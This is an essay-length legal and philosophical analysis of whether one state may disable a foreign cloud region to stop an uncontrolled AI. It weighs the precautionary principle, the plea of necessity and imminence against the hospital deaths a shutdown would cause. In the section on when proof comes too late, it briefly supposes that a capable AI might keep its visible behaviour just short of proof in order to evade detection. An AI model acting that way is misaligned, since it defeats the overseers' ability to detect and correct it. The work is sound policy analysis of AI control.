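People who invoke the precautionary principle may mean only that a government is allowed to act before the evidence is complete. In 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef because of mad cow disease, although scientists were still unsure of the danger to people. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in a judgment that Druzin and colleagues cite, holding that the authorities did not have to wait until the risks "become fully apparent". This permissive version of the principle would answer one objection to a shutdown, but State A would still need another source of authority over machines in State B.

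A stronger version makes action a duty. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, thought Principle 15 could be read this way. State A would then be at fault if it ignored a plausible danger. It could still choose its measures, and investigating the AI or asking the cloud company to suspend accounts might be enough.

The most demanding version of precaution shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry on a risky activity. Under the UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982), activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential harm. A 1992 convention on the northeast Atlantic applied the idea to radioactive waste. States that wanted to keep the option of dumping it at sea had to report studies showing that dumping would not endanger human health or marine life. Judge Christopher Weeramantry justified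 shifting the burden in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, noting that the party creating the danger may hold most of the relevant information.

Druzin and colleagues would like AI developers to bear this burden of proof before they release a product, though they concede that the burden-shifting version lacks sufficient international support. It makes sense before release, when the developer has the information and can wait, but it works badly once an AI is uncontrolled, because nobody is operating it who could offer the proof. The shutdown is also hazardous, so State B could demand that State A first prove that no patient would die, which State A could not do.

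### What international courts have decided

The *EC–Hormones* case (1998) concerned a European Communities ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the Europeans replied that the precautionary principle was a rule of international law. The WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was, saying that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". It held that the principle could not override a trade agreement that required a risk assessment, and the Europeans lost. But it accepted that a responsible government may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected sources. By that standard, State A could act on the fears of a few qualified and respected specialists, as long as they had assessed the risk.

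In *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999), Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Japan's experimental fishing of a depleted stock. The judges said they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but they limited catches and told the parties to act "with prudence and caution", without mentioning the precautionary principle by name. The order was temporary, and arbitrators revoked it the next year because they had no jurisdiction over the dispute. It was also an easy case for caution, because a fishing fleet can catch later what it leaves in the sea now, while deaths caused by a hospital outage cannot be reversed.

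In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove that a mill on the river between the two countries would do no significant damage. The International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting their treaty on the river, but refused to reverse the burden of proof.

The 2011 opinion came from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of ITLOS that deals with mining beyond any country's waters, and addressed what a state owes when it sponsors a mining company there. By requiring sponsors to follow Principle 15, the mining regulations had turned a "non-binding statement" into a binding obligation for that industry. The judges went beyond the regulations and held that precaution is an integral part of due diligence, the care a sponsoring state must always take to prevent damage, so a sponsor that disregards plausible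 indications of risk has failed in its duty. They also saw "a trend" towards making the precautionary approach customary law, which binds states generally because they follow it and accept it as law. A commentary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) called this perhaps the most significant point.

In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice adopted the reasoning about due diligence and applied it to every state's customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The Court also treated the duty to cooperate as customary law, but it did not declare precaution to be custom in its own right. It listed precaution among several "guiding principles" for interpreting other rules, and explained that these principles are not standalone obligations under the climate treaties.

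None of these five decisions holds that the precautionary principle is already binding customary law, though some scholars have argued since the 1990s that it is. The principle binds states when a treaty or regulation incorporates it, and they must consider it when judging how much care their duty to prevent environmental harm requires. Its legal status is much weaker outside environmental and health law.

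### Whether states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about whether this threat exists, but think the alarm of many leading experts is enough to make it a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They also argue that precaution now extends beyond the environment, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the WTO's rules on food safety, and European judgments on public health.

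Druzin and colleagues also argue from the right to life. Human rights treaties forbid states to kill arbitrarily and require them to protect people from threats to their lives. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of these treaties, holds that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable" threats and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a person. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must keep assessing the dangers of AI and must license and supervise the people who develop it, but they leave the detailed rules to others.

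The argument is weakest where it moves from the environment to AI. When the Committee explicitly endorsed precaution, it was writing about environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Many of the European cases involved familiar hazards. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip after experts had warned the authorities that it might. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead but found no violation of the right to life.

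An older European test, from the policing case *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), is whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to somebody's life. If it applied to AI, a threat whose existence is disputed would hardly meet it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the test was designed for dangers to particular individuals, and that a broader approach should apply to grave threats to society.

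Opponents such as the legal scholar John McGinnis argue that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential danger is not, so governments should wait until they know more. If Principle 15 applies to AI, it rules out this reason for delay.

The argument is more convincing for a modest duty than for a drastic one. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk, and that they must take more care when the harm is more probable or more serious. The court could set a stringent standard for climate change because the risk was "indisputably established", which the risk of human extinction from AI is not. By analogy, a state would have to investigate and monitor the danger from AI well before it had to order a regional shutdown.

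A government can also require precautions around shutdowns by law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to build in the ability to shut them down fully. A developer shutting down a model would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

### Whether the duty allows harm in another state

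If states do have a precautionary duty to control AI, in the example it falls mainly on State B. The International Court of Justice says a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent environmental harm from activities in its own territory or under its jurisdiction. The AI is running in State B, so State B would have to investigate and, if necessary, give orders to the cloud company. If State B ignored plausible signs of danger, State A could fairly accuse it of a breach. If a company in State A developed the AI, State A would have duties of its own, such as making the company disclose anything that would help State B find copies.

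A duty to use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent harm gives State A no new powers abroad, so it does not extend to disabling State B's computers. To explain what such duties require, the Court relied on its 2007 judgment about the genocide in Bosnia, in which the judges also noted that every state may act only within the limits of international law.

The same duty also counts against the shutdown. Officials in State A who disable machines in State B are carrying out an activity under State A's control, and they can foresee that it will kill people in another country. Hospital deaths are not environmental damage, so the climate opinion does not cover them directly. But the Court traced the environmental duty to a more general one from 1949, under which a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

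The right to life raises a further difficulty. According to Druzin and colleagues, a killing is arbitrary if the law does not authorize it, if it is disproportionate, or if the state could have used less harmful means. State A would struggle to show that it had no less harmful means if it could have had the AI's accounts suspended instead. It might answer that its human rights duties do not extend to patients in State B. But Druzin and colleagues' argument for restraining AI depends on duties that cross borders, because an AI developed in one country may kill people in another. Anyone who accepts that argument cannot easily reject the same duties when the threat comes from a shutdown.

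Climate policy has a similar problem with protective measures that are themselves dangerous. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but it might also disrupt the weather in countries that never agreed to it. Sulyok (2025) disputes the assumption that international law places no general limits on states that want to develop it. The International Court of Justice expects states to share information, partly so that a climate measure does not itself cause significant harm across a border. It also expects them to use risky technologies with "prudence and caution", and sometimes to notify and consult other states first. A few hours' notice of a shutdown would let State B's hospitals switch to paper records, but it might also give the AI time to copy itself elsewhere.

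Precaution is therefore a much stronger argument for State B shutting down its own region than for State A shutting it down. Without State B's consent, State A would have to plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril and which the International Court of Justice interpreted strictly in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros*.

### Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids everything

Even State B, acting lawfully at home, has to decide whether to order the shutdown. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle cannot help with such choices, because when there are dangers on every side it forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

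In the example, leaving the region running risks a catastrophe. Disabling it would kill about 100 patients and might harm many others, such as families unable to pay for food or medicine. Suspending accounts would kill 5 people. These harms are all serious and irreversible, so a rule against creating any such threat would forbid all three options.

Deaths from an outage are comparatively predictable, which does not help the case for a shutdown. A defender might answer that the principle is meant for uncertain threats, but it would be very strange if patients' deaths counted for less because officials were more confident that they would happen.

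Sunstein thinks people overlook the problem because they notice some risks and neglect others, often depending on which vivid example comes to mind. An official who has been reading about the break-in at Hugging Face will probably think first of runaway AI agents, and a doctor who worked from paper records during the AWS fault of October 2025 will probably think first of outages. Both could sincerely appeal to precaution and reach opposite conclusions.

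### Gardiner's conditions for avoiding the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, responds by restricting the principle to cases where extreme caution is reasonable. He starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed this rule would never cross a road, so Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, recommends it only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum the rule guarantees, and would find the possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Those outcomes must also be realistic, which excludes cases like Pascal's mugger, whose threats depend on magic.

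State A plausibly lacks reliable probabilities, since its advisers' estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand. Human extinction is an unacceptable outcome, and evidence about this particular AI might show whether extinction is a realistic possibility.

The condition about gains is harder to meet. It fits a society that gives up some economic growth to avoid ruin. A shutdown would instead kill 100 people, and State A could call that a small loss only compared with an enormous catastrophe. If the AI might kill 1,000 people, the condition fails. It also fails for Gruetzemacher's Class 2 measures, because cutting off medical care, food and water for billions of people is itself unacceptable.

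A more surprising problem with maximin is that it may recommend doing nothing. Suppose the catastrophe would kill one million people. If State A leaves the region running, the worst outcome is one million deaths. If it disables the region, the worst outcome is that 100 patients die and the catastrophe still happens because a copy of the AI survives elsewhere. The second outcome is worse, so unless the shutdown is certain to work, maximin favors leaving the region running, no matter how much the shutdown would reduce the danger.

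State A could repair the rule by treating both worst outcomes as equally unacceptable and choosing whichever option makes such an outcome less likely. It would then need to know only that a shutdown lowers the chance of catastrophe, not what that chance is. But the repaired rule resembles Bostrom's maxipok, and under it State A would accept 100 deaths for even the tiniest reduction in risk. To avoid that, State A would have to consider how large the reduction is, so it would again need the probability it was trying to do without.

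### Steel's test of consistency

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers the charge of paralysis more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version of the principle has to specify how bad a harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle, applied to the precaution's side effects, does not recommend against it. It is efficient if no other consistent precaution would achieve the same goal with fewer drawbacks.

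Suppose State A's rule is to act against any plausible threat of at least one million deaths. The shutdown would kill about 100 people, so the rule allows it, and State A is no longer paralyzed. If the threshold were 50 deaths, the rule would both recommend and forbid the shutdown. The million-death rule would still forbid a Class 2 shutdown that might kill a billion people.

State A must apply the same standard of evidence to both threats. If it will act on a danger from AI that is only weakly plausible, it must also take seriously equally weak evidence of danger from the shutdown. Disabling another country's hospitals and payment systems could plausibly start a war, and a war could kill a million people. Suspending the accounts is then the more efficient precaution, provided that it gives State A as much protection as it needs.

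Steel's tests are a good reply to Sunstein because they show that precaution does not have to forbid everything, but they leave State A a lot of freedom. It could choose a threshold of one million deaths because it already wanted the shutdown. If no gentler measure were available, a shutdown that killed 900,000 people would then pass both tests even if it reduced the danger by only 1 percent, and State A would need a separate reason to reject it.

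### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

McGinnis cites Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* in his case against regulating AI, but Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein allows in the same book that precaution has "a legitimate place" when people face a potentially catastrophic risk and cannot assign probabilities to it. In such cases, his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" permits a large margin of safety and requires less evidence that the danger is probable. He replaces the cost-benefit test with a requirement to use the least costly means. He also warns that it makes no sense to prevent one catastrophe by creating the risk of another.

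The precautionary principle would change State A's decision only when the break-even probability lies between its two advisers' estimates, as it does if the AI might kill one million people. State A would then try account suspensions and other less disruptive measures first, and if those failed, allow a margin of safety by giving more weight to the more alarmed adviser's estimate.

Whether Sunstein's principle applies depends on what it means to be unable to assign a probability. If a person can always form one, the principle would never apply. If a probability has to rest on a record of similar cases, the principle applies to an uncontrolled AI, but it may also apply to the shutdown. There is hardly any record of governments disabling a foreign cloud region that hosts many hospital systems, and State B might respond in ways that State A's advisers cannot assign a probability to.

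## The case for requiring proof of an imminent danger

A prosecutor has to prove a murder to the same standard as a theft, even though murder is far worse. Some lawyers would hold State A to a similar rule. It would have to prove that the catastrophe was a real threat before anyone weighed it against the 100 hospital deaths. If it could not, the number of lives the catastrophe might take would be irrelevant.

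Requiring proof of an imminent danger sets a threshold that expected-value reasoning lacks. In the break-even formula, a bigger catastrophe always lowers the probability that State A needs, whereas the proof requirement stays the same however many people might die. The requirement also conflicts with the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting. The closest legal rule to the requirement is the plea of necessity, which a state can use to excuse breaking an obligation when it has no other way to avert a grave and imminent peril.

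### The conditions in Article 25

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the plea of necessity in Article 25 of its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has held that the conditions in an earlier, very similar draft reflect customary law.

Legal excuses other than necessity fit an uncontrolled AI badly. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) point out in *The Plea of Necessity* that a state may take countermeasures only against conduct attributable to another state, and that lawyers disagree about whether self-defense covers attackers who do not act for a state. An uncontrolled AI does not act for any state. Necessity does not depend on anyone's wrongdoing, so State A could plead it even if State B were innocent.

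Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, imagines that malware in a Norwegian gas pipeline's control systems is about to burst the pipe, and that security specialists trace the malware's remote control to a server near Moscow. If Norway met the conditions in Article 25, it could destroy the server without first showing that Russia was responsible. Norway's government has officially taken much the same position. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland also accept that the plea of necessity can apply to cyber emergencies.

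State A must be protecting an "essential interest", which is easy to show here. The Commission declined in its commentary to list such interests in advance, but noted that states had relied on the plea to protect civilians and the environment. The interest may also belong to the international community as a whole.

That interest must face a "grave and imminent peril", and State A must establish the peril objectively. Officials' fear that the AI might be dangerous is not enough.

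The shutdown must also be the only way to protect the interest, so State A cannot plead necessity if a lawful alternative would work, even one that costs more or is less convenient. Alternatives include cooperation with other states, so State A would normally have to ask State B for help first.

Britain had a much easier case in 1967, when the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other measures failed, the government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no country protested. But the oil was already spilling, and bombing a wreck did not disrupt hospitals or payment systems.

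A shutdown that removes 20 percent of the risk does not clearly meet the "only way" condition. Article 25 requires the act to be the only way to "safeguard" an interest, and State A's people would still face 80 percent of the risk afterwards. State A could argue that partial protection counts when nothing better exists. It would then have to explain why suspending the AI's accounts, which removes 15 percent of the risk and kills far fewer people, does not also count.

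Whatever the peril, State A cannot plead necessity if the obligation it wants to break rules out the plea, as some humanitarian treaties do, or if State A contributed substantially to the emergency. If a company in State A developed the AI and the government ignored warnings about it, State B would have a strong argument that State A contributed substantially.

### Whether hospitals and payments count

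Under Article 25, State A may not "seriously impair" an essential interest of State B. Germany's government has suggested that some critical infrastructure qualifies as an essential interest, and Lahmann finds this fairly uncontroversial. Both had in mind the infrastructure that a state is defending. But Article 25 also uses the term "essential interest" for the state that is harmed, so State B can make the same argument about its own infrastructure.

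Losing the records of 60 hospitals for 72 hours, causing 100 deaths, is surely a serious impairment. The case of the payment processor is less clear. Three days without card payments might be only a nuisance if people have cash and shops accept it, but would be serious if many families could not buy food or medicine.

If the condition means what it appears to mean, the plea fails here, no matter how grave the peril. Similarly, France holds that measures taken out of necessity must stay peaceful and must not seriously harm the other state's vital interests, according to *Plea of necessity*, part of an online guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center.

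The Commission's own United Nations commentary restates the condition less strictly, as a requirement that the interest State A relies on must outweigh all other considerations, on a reasonable assessment of both sides' interests. Although the commentary presents this as the same rule, the two versions can lead to different results. A flat ban on serious impairment would protect State B's hospitals even from a shutdown that saved a billion people, whereas a balancing test would not. The International Court of Justice has not settled which version applies, because it rejected the plea in its leading case on necessity on other grounds.

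State A might reply that the shutdown serves State B's essential interests on balance, because the catastrophe would kill State B's people too. State A may be right, but State B's government presumably disagrees, or it would have disabled the region itself.

*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* considers a state that shuts down foreign infrastructure on which a larger region depends for communication. Even if the shutdown is lawful toward one country, it may breach obligations to others. State A would therefore also have to justify the harm to each of the other affected countries, including any whose payment apps ran in State B, as Pakistan's SadaPay did in Bahrain.

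### How the Court treated uncertain and distant danger

The leading case on these conditions is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it. It pleaded "ecological necessity", arguing that the project would damage wetlands and the wells that supplied two thirds of Budapest's water.

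The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but it rejected the plea of necessity because Hungary had not established the peril. Serious uncertainty about the effects of the dams could not by itself prove that a peril existed, and imminence "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". The judges did not decide which country's scientists were right, since Hungary had the burden of proof and a real scientific dispute did not meet it.

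The Court's standard was demanding. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences concluded that nobody could evaluate the environmental effects without more data, including at least five years of monitoring after the works at Gabčíkovo were complete. The Court took this as a sign that the scientists had not identified a definite peril, although a supporter of precaution would see it as a reason to stop building.

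Hungary also had alternatives. It could have added gravel to the river below the Nagymaros dam to replace what erosion removed, and purified river water for Budapest. Purification would have cost more, but the Court held that cost did not matter. The judges added that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation. In 1989 it had asked for the works to go faster, only three months before it suspended them.

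Under the Court's test, a distant peril can count as imminent if a state establishes that it is "certain and inevitable." An AI that was certain to cause a catastrophe in ten years would therefore meet the condition, but a 1 percent chance of one tomorrow probably would not.

The United Nations commentary is somewhat less strict. The Commission accepted that informed experts may disagree about whether a peril exists and how grave it is, and that some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily rule out the plea. But the evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the peril. Lahmann, following the international lawyer James Crawford, would give a state some leeway in judging how probable and grave the danger is.

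None of this sets a numerical threshold or settles exactly what a state has to establish. If a peril is just a risk, good evidence of a small risk might be enough. The Army Corps of Engineers had such evidence about flooding in New Orleans, but State A's advisers have nothing comparable. If, however, State A must show that the catastrophe will happen unless it acts, even a perfectly reliable estimate of 1 percent would not be enough. The Court's remarks about possibility and inevitability favor this stricter reading.

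### Imminence in self-defense

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers would also let it act shortly before an attack begins. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, argues that anyone who accepts this must read imminence with "utmost stringency". The attack must be unavoidable, rather than merely possible, and so close that the state has no time to try anything else.

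The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt has long defended a looser reading of imminence, under which a state may strike at its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is some way off. An AI that is about to copy itself out of reach might meet this timing condition, but Schmitt also requires that the attack be almost certain and that the attacker have irrevocably committed itself.

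Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, rejects the last-chance reading in Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025). He counts at most four states that support it, while the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement have repeatedly opposed any widening of self-defense. He also thinks the test is too easy to stretch. Schmitt required the supposed attacker to have the capability to attack when he wrote about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but when he wrote about Israel's strikes on Iran in 2025, he accepted that Iran was likely to acquire a nuclear capability in the near term. A government could stretch the test for AI in the same way, from a system that can cause a catastrophe to one that might soon be able to.

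### "Concrete and direct" advantage in war

The law of armed conflict has a well-developed rule for weighing harm to bystanders, although it does not apply to a peacetime shutdown. A commander may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, that advantage must be "substantial and relatively close". Commanders must disregard advantages that are speculative or would appear only in the long term.

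Attackers have less freedom to disregard uncertain harm. In one scenario, malware has a "moderate likelihood" of spreading from a military system to civilian computers, and the legal analysis still includes the damage to those computers. Under the better-supported view, it also includes damage in a country that is not at war.

A lawyer who applied this rule to the shutdown by analogy would count the patients' deaths because they are foreseeable, but would count the lives saved only if the catastrophe were close and more than speculative. With a 1 in 100 chance of one million deaths, the shutdown would save 2,000 lives in expectation, but the lawyer might well count none of them.

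### What lawyers counted after the Gulf strikes

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 gave lawyers a reason to apply these rules to a shared cloud. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an attacker must count indirect harm if it is foreseeable and leads to death, injury or physical damage. The loss of critical medical services that affect people's health therefore counts, but the loss of access to bank accounts in Dubai counts only if it eventually has physical consequences such as severe hunger.

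By this method, State A would count the 100 deaths but mostly leave out the failure of card payments. CCDCOE counts some of the financial harm. If an attack damages civilian computers, the resulting losses and disruption affect how much weight that damage deserves. An attacker who destroyed a payment company's servers would have to consider those losses and disruption as well as the price of new servers.

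The harm may be hard to foresee, because outsiders can seldom find out which services a particular data center hosts. A state that didn't know about the 60 hospitals might in good faith leave their patients out of its calculation. This is a worrying feature of a rule limited to foreseeable harm, though State A could hardly claim complete ignorance now that the Gulf strikes have publicly disrupted banking and other services.

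Just Security also considers doubt about the target. Iranian state television claimed that the strikes were meant to identify how the data centers supported the enemy's military, but an attacker has to determine what a building is used for before attacking it. By the same reasoning, State A could not switch off a region to find out whether the AI was there. Destroying one data center also brings little advantage if an army keeps copies of its data in several, and surviving copies of an AI similarly limit the benefit of a shutdown.

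Moffet and Travers (2026) take a stricter view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. A missile cannot pick out the military servers in a shared building, so they argue that striking such a building may be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, even if an army uses it. They would also consider hospitals' patient records and the software that manages water and electricity. Their objection is much weaker against a measure that can single out its target, such as suspending the AI's accounts.

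According to Just Security's analysis, however, how much doubt an attacker may accept about a target depends partly on the value of what the attacker hopes to achieve and on how many civilians would suffer if the attacker were mistaken. This makes a fixed threshold of proof harder to defend.

### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Courts have heard claims that the world might end. In 2008, before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. They feared its collisions might create a black hole or an exotic form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case because the United States' role in the project was too small for American environmental law to apply. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner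 to sue.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt more directly with the size of the stakes. In 2010, it refused a complaint from a German citizen who wanted her government to try to stop the experiments at CERN, the European organization that runs the collider. The judges held that even though she alleged the destruction of the Earth, she still had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiments and that outcome. They also worried that people could block any research if general warnings were enough.

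These decisions support requiring evidence even when the stakes are enormous, but they give less support to a high threshold of proof. The German judges required only a coherent account of how the harm might happen, and many AI researchers could supply one. Physicists could also answer fears about the collider by pointing out that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth, whereas there is no comparable record for uncontrolled AI.

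The shutdown would also do far more harm than a court order to stop the collider, since it would kill 100 people rather than delay some physics research. It seems reasonable to demand better evidence from State A than from someone who wants to postpone an experiment.

### When proof comes too late

Supporters of precaution would object that proof may come too late, as Vanuatu's ambassador did about the climate. In Gruetzemacher's terms, regaining control may go from "extremely costly" to "impossible" while investigators are still collecting evidence. A capable AI might also learn what counts as proof and keep its visible behavior just short of it.

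Waiting could do great harm. Suppose good evidence supports a 1 in 10 chance that the AI will kill one million people. The shutdown would save an expected 20,000 lives but cause 100 deaths. A rule that required the catastrophe to be more likely than not would still forbid the shutdown.

One reply is that State A has to prove only a danger, so it need not wait for the damage. If investigators found that the AI had designed a biological weapon and ordered the materials, State A could act before anyone fell ill. This answers the objection if the AI leaves traces that people have time to find, but not if it hides its plans or acts within minutes.

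A more practical reply is that states can agree in advance on what to do in an emergency. The threshold limits only what State A may do to State B without permission, so it does not stop State A from monitoring the AI, warning hospitals, or asking the cloud company to suspend accounts. After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, governments adopted a convention on when states may intervene against oil pollution on the high seas. State B could likewise consent in advance to a shutdown under agreed conditions. Consent is a separate excuse in the Articles on State Responsibility that does not require an imminent peril.

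Defenders of the threshold also warn of error and abuse. Germany invoked necessity in 1914 to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg, and the United Nations commentary calls this perhaps the classic abuse of the plea. In Opinio Juris, Heller warns that a looser test for self-defense would lead to honest mistakes about other states' intentions and, more often, to pretexts for aggression.

The case for a threshold depends on how much officials overestimate the danger. Suppose there are 100 alarms, and officials put the chance of one million deaths at 1 in 100 each time. If they are right, shutting down a region every time kills 10,000 people and saves 200,000 expected lives. If they have overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the shutdowns still kill 10,000 people but save only 2,000 expected lives. A threshold that prevents these shutdowns makes sense if officials exaggerate that badly,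 but leads to far more deaths than it prevents if their estimates are accurate.

A compromise would let the required probability fall as the possible harm grows, which is roughly how Just Security treats doubt about a target. But if the probability falls in exact proportion to the harm, the compromise is the same as the break-even formula. To keep a real threshold, lawyers would have to set a minimum probability that stays the same however many lives are at risk. For example, they might require evidence about the particular AI rather than general arguments that AI is dangerous.

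A leader might also decide that the law is wrong in an extreme case, order the shutdown anyway, and accept responsibility for it. Heller has some sympathy for the complaint that making a state wait for the first blow would be absurd, but he answers that an absurd rule can still be law. If Hungary's position in 1997 is a guide, the state would owe compensation whether or not the law excused the shutdown. Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded.

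### Applying the threshold to State B's region

In the original example, State A's two advisers give estimates that differ by a factor of ten thousand, and the state could have the AI's accounts suspended. In a second version, investigators find that the AI has designed a biological weapon and paid a laboratory to make it within two days. The cloud company has tried to suspend the accounts and failed, and State B refuses to act. The table applies the conditions in Article 25 to both versions.

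| Condition | Original example | Example with proof |
|---|---|---|
| Essential interest | Met | Met |
| Grave and imminent peril | Not met, because the danger is not established | Met |
| Only way to protect the interest | Not met while suspending accounts remains possible | Probably met, if partial protection counts |
| No serious impairment of State B's essential interests | Not met on the plain wording | Not met on the plain wording, but probably met if the two interests are balanced |
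| No substantial contribution by State A | Depends on State A's part in creating the AI | Depends on State A's part in creating the AI |

The plea in the original example would still fail if the possible death toll were eight billion rather than one million. The danger would be graver but no better proven, and suspending the accounts would still be possible. If the danger were proven, the number of lives at risk would matter, but only if lawyers read the protection for State B's hospitals as a balancing test.

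Even then, Article 25 might not apply. According to the United Nations commentary, it is not meant to cover conduct that the rules on the use of force already regulate. Arimatsu and Schmitt report wide agreement that states may invoke self-defense against cyber operations that injure people or destroy things. If disabling the region would foreseeably kill 100 patients, State B could argue that the shutdown was an armed attack. State A would then need State B's consent, authorization from the UN Security Council, or a valid claim of self-defense against an AI that belongs to no state.

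## The case that some harms may not be traded

Even if State A could prove that the AI was about to cause a catastrophe, it would owe an explanation to the 100 patients who would die in the shutdown. An expected-value reasoner would tell them that the shutdown saves more people than it kills. But a patient who dies gains nothing from the survival of strangers, and no single person bears all the losses and receives all the gains. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons, and some conclude that adding up lives leaves out what State A owes to each patient.

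Taken strictly, the idea that nobody can add up harms to different people implies that five deaths are no worse than one, and that a rescuer has no reason to save five strangers rather than one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* points out. Few deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome, accept this conclusion. Most think numbers matter in a rescue but deny that a better total is enough to justify killing someone.

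### The German ruling on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands. After this incident and the attacks of September 11, 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would avert the danger. The air force first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft.

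The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) voided the air force's power to shoot down hijacked passenger planes. Passengers and crew cannot escape the hijackers or the air force. The judges held that by shooting them down, the state would treat them as mere objects, "killed as a means to save others", which violates the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity. The state must also protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

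Defenders of the law argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The judges answered that a person's dignity does not depend on how long she has left to live, and that officials could seldom be sure she was doomed. (They also held that the federal government had no power to use military weapons in disaster relief, so the provision fell even for planes carrying only hijackers.)

Doubt about the facts was a secondary reason for the ruling. A pilots' association told the judges that fighter pilots can approach a suspicious plane only to a limited extent, and that the hijackers' aims generally remain speculative until the end. The order to shoot might therefore come too early. The judges accepted this and found it inconceivable that a statute could authorize the deliberate killing of innocent people, "especially when such uncertainties exist". Their use of "especially" suggests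 that they would have rejected the law even if better information had been available.

The patients in State B are as helpless as the passengers, but they have more in common with people standing under the falling debris. The judges recognized that the state had to protect those people too, and witnesses had said that the air force should not fire if debris was certain to hurt people in a densely populated area. But the judges left that danger to be weighed in each case rather than treating it as a reason to strike down the law. They also saw no dignity problem in shooting down an unmanned aircraft, which is roughly comparable to an uncontrolled AI. The ruling therefore gives less support to an absolute ban on shutdowns than its most famous passages suggest, although 100 foreseeable deaths would still count heavily against a shutdown.

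### Doing harm and allowing it

If State A disables the region, it seems to kill people itself, whereas if it leaves the region running, it allows an AI to kill people. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a judge whose only way to stop a riot that will kill five people is to frame and execute an innocent man. She thought this would be wrong because the judge would kill one person, whereas otherwise he would merely allow five to die.

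Foot based the difference between doing and allowing harm on rights, arguing that a right against interference is generally stronger than a right to help. Warren Quinn also argued that if others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would not really be his. It would belong to the community, which could use it for the greatest total benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* quotes Quinn's argument at length.

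It is less obvious that State A would kill the patients. Most would die of an illness or injury that the hospital's systems had helped to hold back until the shutdown. Philosophers have studied similar cases. If a man jumps from a burning building and his enemy pulls away the firefighters' net, the enemy has surely killed him. But a doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others seems only to let the first patient die.

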